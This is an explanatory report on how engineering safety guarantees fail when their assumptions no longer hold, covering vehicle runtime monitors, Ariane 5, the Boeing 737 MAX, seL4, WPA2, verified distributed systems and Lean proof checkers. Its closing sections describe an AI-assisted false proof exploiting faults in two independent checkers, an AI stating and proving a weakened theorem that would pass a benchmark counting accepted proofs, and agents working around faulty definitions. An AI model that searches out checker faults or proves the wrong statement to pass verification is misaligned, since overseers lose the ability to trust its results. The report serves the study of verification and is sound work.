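With A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the formula gives the car 27.5 m if its brakes are perfect. If the designer allows for braking as weak as 5 m/s² (Δ = 0.625), it gives 42.8 m, and the car stops in time on the wet road without having to detect that the road is wet. The prediction monitor can provide the same protection during use if its permitted deviation is wide enough to include braking at 5 m/s².

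Margins make a vehicle slower. Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² could safely move past obstacles. With 1.25 m of clearance in a corridor, it could travel at 1.48 m/s past stationary obstacles but only 0.77 m/s past obstacles that might move at 1 m/s. With 0.25 m of clearance in a doorway, those limits were 0.61 and 0.12 m/s. A more powerful robot with a slower controller, among obstacles that might move at 2 m/s, could not go through the doorway at all. The designer also has to choose the minimum Δ, which is a new assumption. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the car would need 200 m to stop.

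The other solution is to test the brakes while there is plenty of room. If the car brakes fully for 0.1 s when it is 60 m from the obstacle, the model monitor raises the same alarm, but 58 m remain and the car needs only 38 m to stop. That leaves 20 m to spare, or about one second of driving. Gentle braking would not reveal the problem, because a road that allows 5 m/s² can also deliver 3 m/s², so the car would respond as the model predicts. Drivers might dislike repeated hard braking on an empty road, and each test checks only the stretch of road where it takes place.

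### A neural driver in a simulator that did not match

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied these methods to neural networks driving on a simulated highway. They proved that a car in a single lane never hits the car in front, however long the trip, if it follows certain rules about when it may accelerate or coast. The proof allows the car in front to brake at full strength at any time, but assumes only a minimum braking strength for the car behind.

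The simulator differed from the written specification behind the proof. The networks supplied with it raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s instead of controlling the brakes directly. If a car was doing 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up. The researchers therefore trained a new network that could brake, coast or accelerate directly. Other differences remained. The simulator always gave the car its maximum braking, and it occasionally produced speeds outside the specified limits. It also moved the cars in time steps so coarse that some crashes disappeared when the researchers used finer ones.

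These differences interfered with one of the two guards Prebet and colleagues tested, a *shield* that picks the network's preferred action from those the controller monitor allows. The shield normally restricts the network only while a model monitor confirms that the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. In this simulator, the full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states, so they relaxed the monitor to check only that the current state satisfies the invariant, which here means roughly that the car could still stop behind the one in front. Even then, they had to widen the check's speed limits to keep the shield on.

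The relaxed check still detects a car that is already too close, whatever the cause, and the controller monitor still examines every action. But nothing now tests whether the car moves as the model predicts. In the wet-road example, a check like this would keep passing for 0.73 s, because it calculates the stopping distance from the assumed braking of 8 m/s². It fails only when the remaining distance is too short even for brakes that strong, so by then a car with weaker brakes cannot stop in time. Mitsch and Platzer had rejected the invariant as a monitor for this reason in 2016.

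The guards worked well where the assumptions held. In one test, the car in front braked hard and the network's car had only the minimum braking strength assumed in the proof. The network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs when it drove alone, but never with the shield or with a simpler guard that overrides unsafe actions. These results show that the guards can correct a network that drives badly, but not what happens when the model is wrong, because the braking strength never fell below the assumed minimum.

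The study also found that a network with a good test record can still be unsafe. In the ordinary simulator the cars in front seldom braked hard, so the first network had not learned to allow for it. The researchers trained a second network with frequent emergency braking, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. But a verification tool found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the second network violated the safety conditions, and simulations that started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and blamed the simulator, though they acknowledge that the model may be at fault in other cases.

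### Learning with several possible models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a controller that starts with several models, each with its own proof. The controller may take only actions that are safe under all of them. After each action, it discards any model that the measurements contradict, which usually leaves it more actions to choose from. It can also choose safe actions that help tell the models apart.

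Suppose the car's candidate models allow braking at 8, 5 and 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, it must at first assume the weakest braking and stay 67 m from any obstacle. If it then brakes hard for 0.1 s and slows by 0.5 m/s, it can discard the models that predicted 0.8 and 0.3 m/s. From then on it needs 40 m. The car thus reduces its margin only after it has tested how well it can brake on that road.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the system never reaches an unsafe state if one of the initial models is accurate and some action is always safe under every remaining model. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that followed another car, with an unknown factor multiplying its acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had no safety violations and crashed 204 fewer times than an earlier version of the shield that Prebet and colleagues later used.

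The factor stayed constant within each episode and the accurate model was among the candidates, but neither is certain on a real road. A car that had discarded the weaker models on dry asphalt would be unprepared for a wet stretch, unless a single model covered both. If no candidate is accurate, the measurements may eventually contradict them all. With no models left, the published algorithm allows every action, because it excludes only actions that a remaining model rules out. A practical system would need a separate rule for that case, such as slowing down.

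### Giving each assumption a probability

The monitors described so far give a pass or fail result. Ruchkin and colleagues, who studied the underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, instead estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates into one figure for the whole guarantee. They first write the assumptions the guarantee needs as a logical formula. They then calibrate each monitor on data so that when it outputs 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.

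The right way to combine the estimates depends on how the assumptions are related. Suppose a guarantee needs both good grip and an accurate speed sensor, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the two are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If nobody knows how they are related, the probability could be anywhere from 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 to 0.8. With ten assumptions at 0.9 each, the probability is about 0.35 if they are independent, but the lowest possible value is zero. A cautious rule that uses the lowest possible value therefore becomes useless as the list of assumptions grows.

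Ruchkin and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of the underwater vehicle and of an underpowered car climbing a hill. The combined figure was better calibrated than the individual monitors and could predict safety violations. For a car on the road, such a figure could fall before any braking, for example when the temperature drops below freezing, so the car could slow down while it still had room. But a monitor calibrated on roads during one winter may give the wrong probabilities the next winter.

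## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX: safety analyses that no longer fitted the vehicle

A car's software can compare measurements with a model because engineers wrote the model's assumptions as equations. But many safety analyses exist only as documents, and a false assumption in a document stays there until somebody rereads it. The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from an older rocket, along with a safety argument that held only for the older rocket's flight path. Boeing made a flight-control function on the 737 MAX about four times as powerful, but the documented safety analysis still described the weaker version.

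### A navigation unit from an older rocket

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), written for the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES, traces the loss to a number too large for the space the software allocated for it.

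Ariane 5 carried an inertial reference unit, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's orientation and speed. The unit sent these figures to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The unit's design, especially its software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One part of the software aligned the unit before launch by finding the vertical and north while the rocket stood still. It also calculated the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal speed the unit senses. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Any value outside that range caused an error.

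The engineers had analysed every operation that might cause this kind of conversion error and found seven variables at risk. Because the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

That conclusion was correct for horizontal bias on Ariane 4, which does not gain enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to reach the limit. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast, and its horizontal bias passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data from either rocket to check the unprotected variables.

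The calculation served no purpose by then, because alignment is meaningless once the rocket moves. It was still running because of a feature added for earlier Ariane rockets more than ten years before. If controllers halted a countdown in its last few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket might miss its launch window. The designers therefore let the alignment software run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. On Flight 501, the function would have switched off about ten seconds after it caused the failure.

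### Why the identical backup failed first

Ariane 5 had a second inertial unit on standby, with the same hardware and software. It measured the same motion, calculated the same excessive value and shut down first. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

This shutdown followed the unit's specification, which required it to report a failure, store a record of it and stop its processor after any software error. Stopping is reasonable if the error comes from a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. If each unit has a one in a thousand chance of an independent random fault during a launch, both fail in one launch in a million. If there is also a one in ten thousand chance that the flight brings a condition their shared software can't handle, the chance of losing both rises to just over one in ten thousand,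 about a hundred times higher. A third identical unit would hardly reduce it.

After the shutdown, the active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, the boosters tore loose, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket, as designed.

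The failed assumption went undetected until the number overflowed. The processor detected that error only 2.3 seconds before the rocket broke up, and the programmed response disabled two healthy navigation units because of a calculation that served no purpose. The Inquiry Board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. It blamed the programme's tendency to plan only for random hardware faults and to treat software as correct until shown otherwise.

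### Tests without the new flight path

The Inquiry Board concluded that the supplier would have exposed the failure if it had mounted a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The supplier had tested the unit in harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 required, but never with the new countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification.

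Simulations of complete flights, which used much of the rocket's real equipment, were another opportunity to catch the fault. The project had planned to include the inertial units' real electronics and software, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The engineers argued that the units were already fully qualified on their own and that the test signals would not be precise enough. Their simulator also updated only every six milliseconds, while the units worked in one-millisecond steps.

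The Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better. A model that only supplied correct navigation data could not reveal an unknown error. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the trajectory from Flight 501.

### A function that grew during development

The Boeing 737 MAX is a later version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the aircraft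 might have failed the handling requirements for certification without MCAS. The review's members came from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities.

In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airliners seldom make, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly at low speed near a stall. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

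MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, alternating between flights. These sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

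The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documented safety analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed settings. Boeing added the low-speed settings in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers saw no documented safety analysis for any revision after C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the analysis did not need updating.

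Another Boeing study examined how failures combine. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS. The study therefore did not cover a false reading from one sensor alone, which occurred in both accidents.

Boeing's engineers also did not see MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a function of that name. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The 737 MAX version lacked these safeguards, so the tanker's record was weak evidence that the MAX version was safe.

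### Four seconds to respond

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that Boeing reassessed the hazard after raising the limit, using pilots in a motion simulator, and kept the existing rating. For normal flight, that rating was "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and it did not require a second sensor. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) shows how much the rating depended on pilots. Boeing assumed that they would readily notice an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, hold the nose up with the control column, and quickly adjust the stabiliser with the electric trim switches to relieve the force. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off the electric trim.

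FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it by 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Under its original limit of 0.6 degrees, MCAS would have stopped after 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to act. Reaching the new limit would take 9.3 seconds, so the assumption about pilots' reactions became much more important, because only a pilot could now stop the movement at about one degree.

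The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second assumption. The three-second reaction time dates to guidance from the 1960s, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected.

Boeing's simulator tests made the problem easier to recognise than it would be in flight. The engineers moved the stabiliser directly, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavy. In a real flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and causes alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated these effects.

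In an early simulation in November 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Another pilot responded in about four seconds. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating, assuming that some pilots would react too slowly. The House committee found the slow result in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, and Boeing could find no record of having shared them with the FAA. The result was a good reason to test more airline pilots, though a single slow response does not show how often they would be slow.

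Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time. If the reading was still high, MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot used the trim switches. If a pilot takes out only 2 degrees after each 2.5-degree movement, the remaining error grows by half a degree each time and equals a full MCAS movement after five activations.

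In June 2016, a test pilot reported that MCAS was counteracting his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer wrote that this was not a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could over time end up "in a large mistrim". Attendees at a meeting that month also discussed false sensor readings and concluded that they did not require a redesign. Boeing later told the House committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the situation with well-understood techniques.

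### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off in Indonesia with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS activated several times before the captain cut off the electric trim, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The crew landed safely. The captain reported several alerts but not his use of the cutout switches, which would have been valuable information for the next crew.

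That crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning, as Flight 610. The pilots countered the first automatic movement, which lasted ten seconds, but did not cut off the electric trim. Later in the flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The change added a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. Pilots now had better information, but the aircraft's safety still depended on them recognising the fault among the other alerts.

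Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. After MCAS had trimmed the nose down twice, the crew cut off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. The manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and imbalance increase. Flight data suggest the crew had restored electric power to the trim about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated again and the nose dropped.

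The NTSB compared these two flights with the earlier Lion Air flight and found that the three crews had responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are too few to show how most crews would behave, but the crew that landed safely needed several activations and a third pilot's help to reach a solution that Boeing had expected within seconds.

### Findings and responses

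The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. It did not analyse whether the accident pilots acted correctly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found a wider problem in how Boeing and the FAA assessed changes to an existing design. The rule they followed worked for separate changes but did not require them to analyse all the interactions between those changes. Boeing had spread the description of MCAS over several documents, and nobody had assessed the function as a whole.

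The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, is the harshest of the three and accuses Boeing of playing down MCAS to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting support this accusation. They record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could increase both. On the morning in March 2016 when senior managers approved the larger limit, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

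Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the expanded function many times and that FAA staff had watched it operate during test flights. The House committee accepts that some communications mentioned the new operating range. But watching a function work normally in flight does not show what happens when its sensor fails, and the certification plans did not describe the expansion. The FAA had also handed approval of the safety analyses involving MCAS to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances".

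### Where each assumption was recorded and who could have reopened it

The Ariane partners had agreed that horizontal bias would stay small, but the source code gave no reason for leaving the variable unprotected. The large volume of other documents effectively hid the decision from outside reviewers. The supplier could not have discovered the conflict from its specification, which left out the new trajectory. The partners were best placed to notice it, because they had made the decision jointly and also controlled the specification. They should have reopened the decision when they chose to put the unit in a rocket with a different flight path. A short calculation from the planned trajectory could have shown whether horizontal bias would stay small, years before launch.

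Boeing's assumption about pilots was much easier to find. It appeared in the company's hazard assessments and came from published FAA guidance, which may have made it seem safer than it was. The engineers responsible for the safety analysis could have reconsidered it, and so could the people who approved the analysis for the FAA. The clearest occasion to do so was the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. They had another later that year, when the test pilot had trouble trimming, and the Lion Air crash showed that the assumption had failed in service.

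Comparing the duplicate units during flight could have caught the fault on the 737 MAX, but not on Ariane 5. The rocket's two inertial units shared a design error, calculated the same value and failed almost together, so a comparison would have revealed nothing. The 737 MAX's two sensors disagreed strongly from around take-off, before the pilots retracted the flaps and MCAS could activate. MCAS did not use the second sensor, but software that compared the two could have switched MCAS off in time, without having to work out which sensor was wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw nothing unsafe when it tried high-speed turns without MCAS in a simulator, though its tests were limited.

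### Changes to design and certification

ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996) announced a stricter qualification review for every part of the launcher, with specialised audits. The Inquiry Board then recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible before every mission. It wanted specifications and tests to include the trajectory. It also wanted engineers to identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software and check them against the restrictions on each piece of equipment. The Board considered a written list of these restrictions essential for every mission-critical device, because such a list would have helped to reveal the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. It asked outside reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments instead of just confirming that someone had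 done the checks.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and promised to describe it in the pilots' manuals. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement among the safety issues. In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail.

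Even with a second sensor, manufacturers still have to predict what pilots will do when some other system fails. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to have manufacturers recheck their assumptions about pilots' responses on other airliners, taking all the likely alerts into account. It also called for validated methods of testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures. A joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that the existing methods needed improvement.

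## Software proved correct that failed outside its proof

The Ariane engineers' assumption about horizontal speed was hard to find among their documents. Engineers who use proof-checking software to prove a program correct have to write down many of their assumptions, because the software rejects any step that lacks a justification. Such programs can still fail, usually because the proof does not cover the part that failed or because the proved statement is not quite what people wanted.

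### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A *specification* is a description, in formal logic, of what a program must do and what it may assume about its surroundings, such as the network or the disk. For a sorting program, it might require that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. Engineers then prove that every possible run of the program meets the specification, writing the proof in a language that lets a *proof checker* confirm each step.

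That sorting specification is incomplete, because a program that returns an empty list for every input meets it. The specification also has to require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A proof checker would not reveal the omission, because the proof that the program meets the specification is valid.

The *trusted base* is everything that has to be correct for the proof to apply to the running program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include in it the specification, the verification tools, the compiler, and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program runs on. If all of these are correct, the proof covers every input, including those no tester would think to try.

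### What the seL4 developers assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers have proved that its C code meets its specification, and on some processors that the compiled code does too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take for granted:

- The handwritten assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors).
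- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one for memory addresses, and they do not affect its behaviour.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has loaded the kernel properly and left it in a consistent state.
- The developers have found all the conditions that keep the kernel's own use of virtual memory safe.
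- Devices that can write directly to memory, without going through the processor, are absent or do not misbehave.
- For the confidentiality proof only, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that their proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, checked this proof correctly, but they worry much less about these assumptions. In 2009 they also had to trust the compiler, but automatic tools now verify its output on the supported processors.

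*Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, explains that the proof fails unless every C function the kernel can call has either a proof or an explicit assumption. This check prevents anyone from forgetting a function, but it does not cover facts about the physical machine. For virtual memory, the developers say that users have to trust them to have thought of every condition. The kernel also cannot enforce the assumption about devices, so a company that adds a network card with direct access to memory has to verify the card's driver or restrict where the card can write.

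The developers know that the assumption about information leaks is false, because their model leaves out timing. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of weaknesses in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. Another program may be able to infer secrets from those traces by measuring how long later operations take.

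The proofs that seL4's code meets its specification and that programs cannot alter data without permission still held after Spectre, because neither depends on the assumption about leaks and the affected processors still computed the right results. The confidentiality proof also remained valid, because it covers only the channels in its model, such as data the kernel stores. But a customer who took it to mean that no secret could leak would have been wrong, even before Spectre was disclosed in 2018. A timing leak doesn't change the kernel's ordinary behaviour, so it can't be detected by comparing that behaviour with a model, as a car can do with its braking.

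### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi traffic for more than a decade. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers had published a proof that this exchange, called a handshake, keeps the key secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. But in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could decrypt some of the traffic.

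Once the two sides have a key, each device *installs* it, meaning that the device starts using the key to encrypt and sets a packet counter to its starting value. The encryption is safe only if the device never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. Vanhoef and Piessens found that many devices could install a key they were already using, which restarted the counter.

The proof and the finding were both right. The attacker never learned the key, but repeated counter values can expose encrypted data even without it. The proof did not model when or how often a device installs the key, so it could not rule out a second installation.

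Manufacturers issued patches, but *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* gave the first formal argument that these were sufficient only in 2020. Its model included key installation and let the attacker exploit repeated counter values, whereas earlier models of this kind had treated encryption as perfect. Without the patches, the model reproduced the 2017 attacks. The researchers proved that certain countermeasures prevent those attacks and a much larger class. The work took about twelve person-months, partly because the standard is more than three thousand pages long.

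### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues searched for gaps of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code and tested the servers while disturbing their network traffic and disk operations, and found 16 bugs.

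| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified interface code | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

The proof assumes that the interface code, which connects the proved program to the operating system, behaves in certain ways. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A single lost packet could keep an update from ever reaching the users of one server. Verdi had a bug in code generated from the verified program itself. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on the leading server ran out of stack memory, a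 failure the proof did not cover.

Bugs in the verification tools could let a false claim pass without warning. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's report only as far as the line giving the number of errors, so it missed a later line saying that the prover had died. The prover crashed because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. As a result, even a program that asserted a falsehood passed verification, and the build took about as long as usual.

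IronFleet's servers filtered out duplicate requests, but its specification did not require them to. To demonstrate this, the researchers changed seven lines of code so that the servers stopped filtering, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of the guarantee did not include exactly-once execution. A programmer who built a payment service on IronFleet would still need to know that a later change could remove the filtering and pass verification.

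The proofs covered the logic of the protocols, and none of the 16 bugs were there, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs. One year of reports about four unverified systems in everyday use included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users, but they still conclude that verification makes the parts it covers more reliable. An error in a proved part can survive only if another error in the specification or the tools happens to hide it. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in its interface code.

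The interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools were only a few hundred lines each, so the researchers recommend focusing tests on them. Their test kit, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs, reorders and duplicates packets, simulates disk errors, and gives the verifier programs it should reject.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in April 2026 that had a similar outcome. Ten AI agents had written a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger kirancodes had another AI agent run the code on about 106 million automatically varied inputs, without telling it that the code was verified.

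The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need, and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. The compression theorem would not have prevented the crash, because it applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, and users also open files from other sources.

### False proofs that checkers accepted

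Lean checks proofs with a fairly small program called a kernel, which mathematicians and AI companies now rely on for very large proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote independently, accepted the disproof.

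*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), traced the false proof's acceptance to two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel failed to check part of a definition, while nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check. The false proof used an expression that both programs accepted. Kumar thought the combination was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a recent report of the nanoda fault.

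Two checkers, like Ariane 5's two navigation units, seldom fail together if their faults are independent and random. That reasoning applies to honest mistakes, but not when a person or an AI system searches for any proof that both checkers will accept. The search can succeed whenever each checker has a fault that the same proof can exploit, even if an ordinary proof would rarely trigger both.

The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a bug report. The official notice, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), advised users who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Six days earlier, the same reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had announced a fix for another kernel fault, which a user had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That fault mattered only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect the recommended procedure for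 checking suspicious proofs.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had detected an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence against this view. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can detect some of the first one's errors, although there is still little evidence from past use, since nobody had published a false theorem that relied on these mistakes.

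Faults outside Lean's kernel can also mislead users. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a fault in a Lean string function makes a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear checked, with the usual blue marks beside it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes those marks as sufficient for everyday work. But it groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately misleading ones, and recommends a stricter tool called comparator for both.

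Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes another such tool, SafeVerify. SafeVerify takes one file of statements to be proved and another of proofs. It confirms that they match, rechecks everything with the kernel and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that last restriction, an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean came with four additional checkers by October. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved under close human supervision that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, assuming that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's code. However, the official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche's guarantee depends partly on the program it is meant to double-check. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could also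 affect con-leche, so the developers added a version in Rust, which is unlikely to share such a fault.

Proof size is becoming a problem for all these checkers. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

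Even a perfect checker accepts a correct proof of a statement that nobody meant to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a textbook theorem as an example: a continuous function on a nonempty, closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum. Formally, there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the author forgets to require that the set is nonempty, the statement is false, and a failed proof attempt may reveal the mistake. If the author instead swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement becomes "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true because x can be y itself, so the proof succeeds immediately without revealing the mistake.

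AI systems make subtler errors of this kind. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes Claude Code trying to state and prove a formula for the area of a four-sided figure whose corners lie on a circle. The intended statement defines the area geometrically, but Claude's version took the area as a given number and added a hypothesis that already described how to compute it from triangles. Lean accepted the proof, so a benchmark that counted accepted proofs would have marked it correct.

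Checking against a reference answer does not always help, because *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found reference statements that differ from the text they should express. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, has corrected 291 unfaithful statements, of which 48% misrepresented the original problem and another 35% had semantic errors. The project regularly runs AI provers on its statements, partly because a solution may show that a statement was wrong.

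Attempting a proof also exposed errors in program specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports faulty statements in 31 problems, 1% of the total. In 26 of them, the researchers found an input for which two descriptions of the correct output disagreed. This method misses any mistake that both descriptions share, so people also compared the descriptions with the original problem.

When a proof attempt fails, it can be hard to tell whether the proof is difficult or a definition is wrong. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes this problem among AI agents translating a textbook into Lean. One agent left out a condition at the very end of a long definition, and an agent working on a later proof kept failing without knowing why. Agents that inherit a faulty definition also tend to work around it instead of correcting it, and eventually somebody has to undo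 everything built on it.

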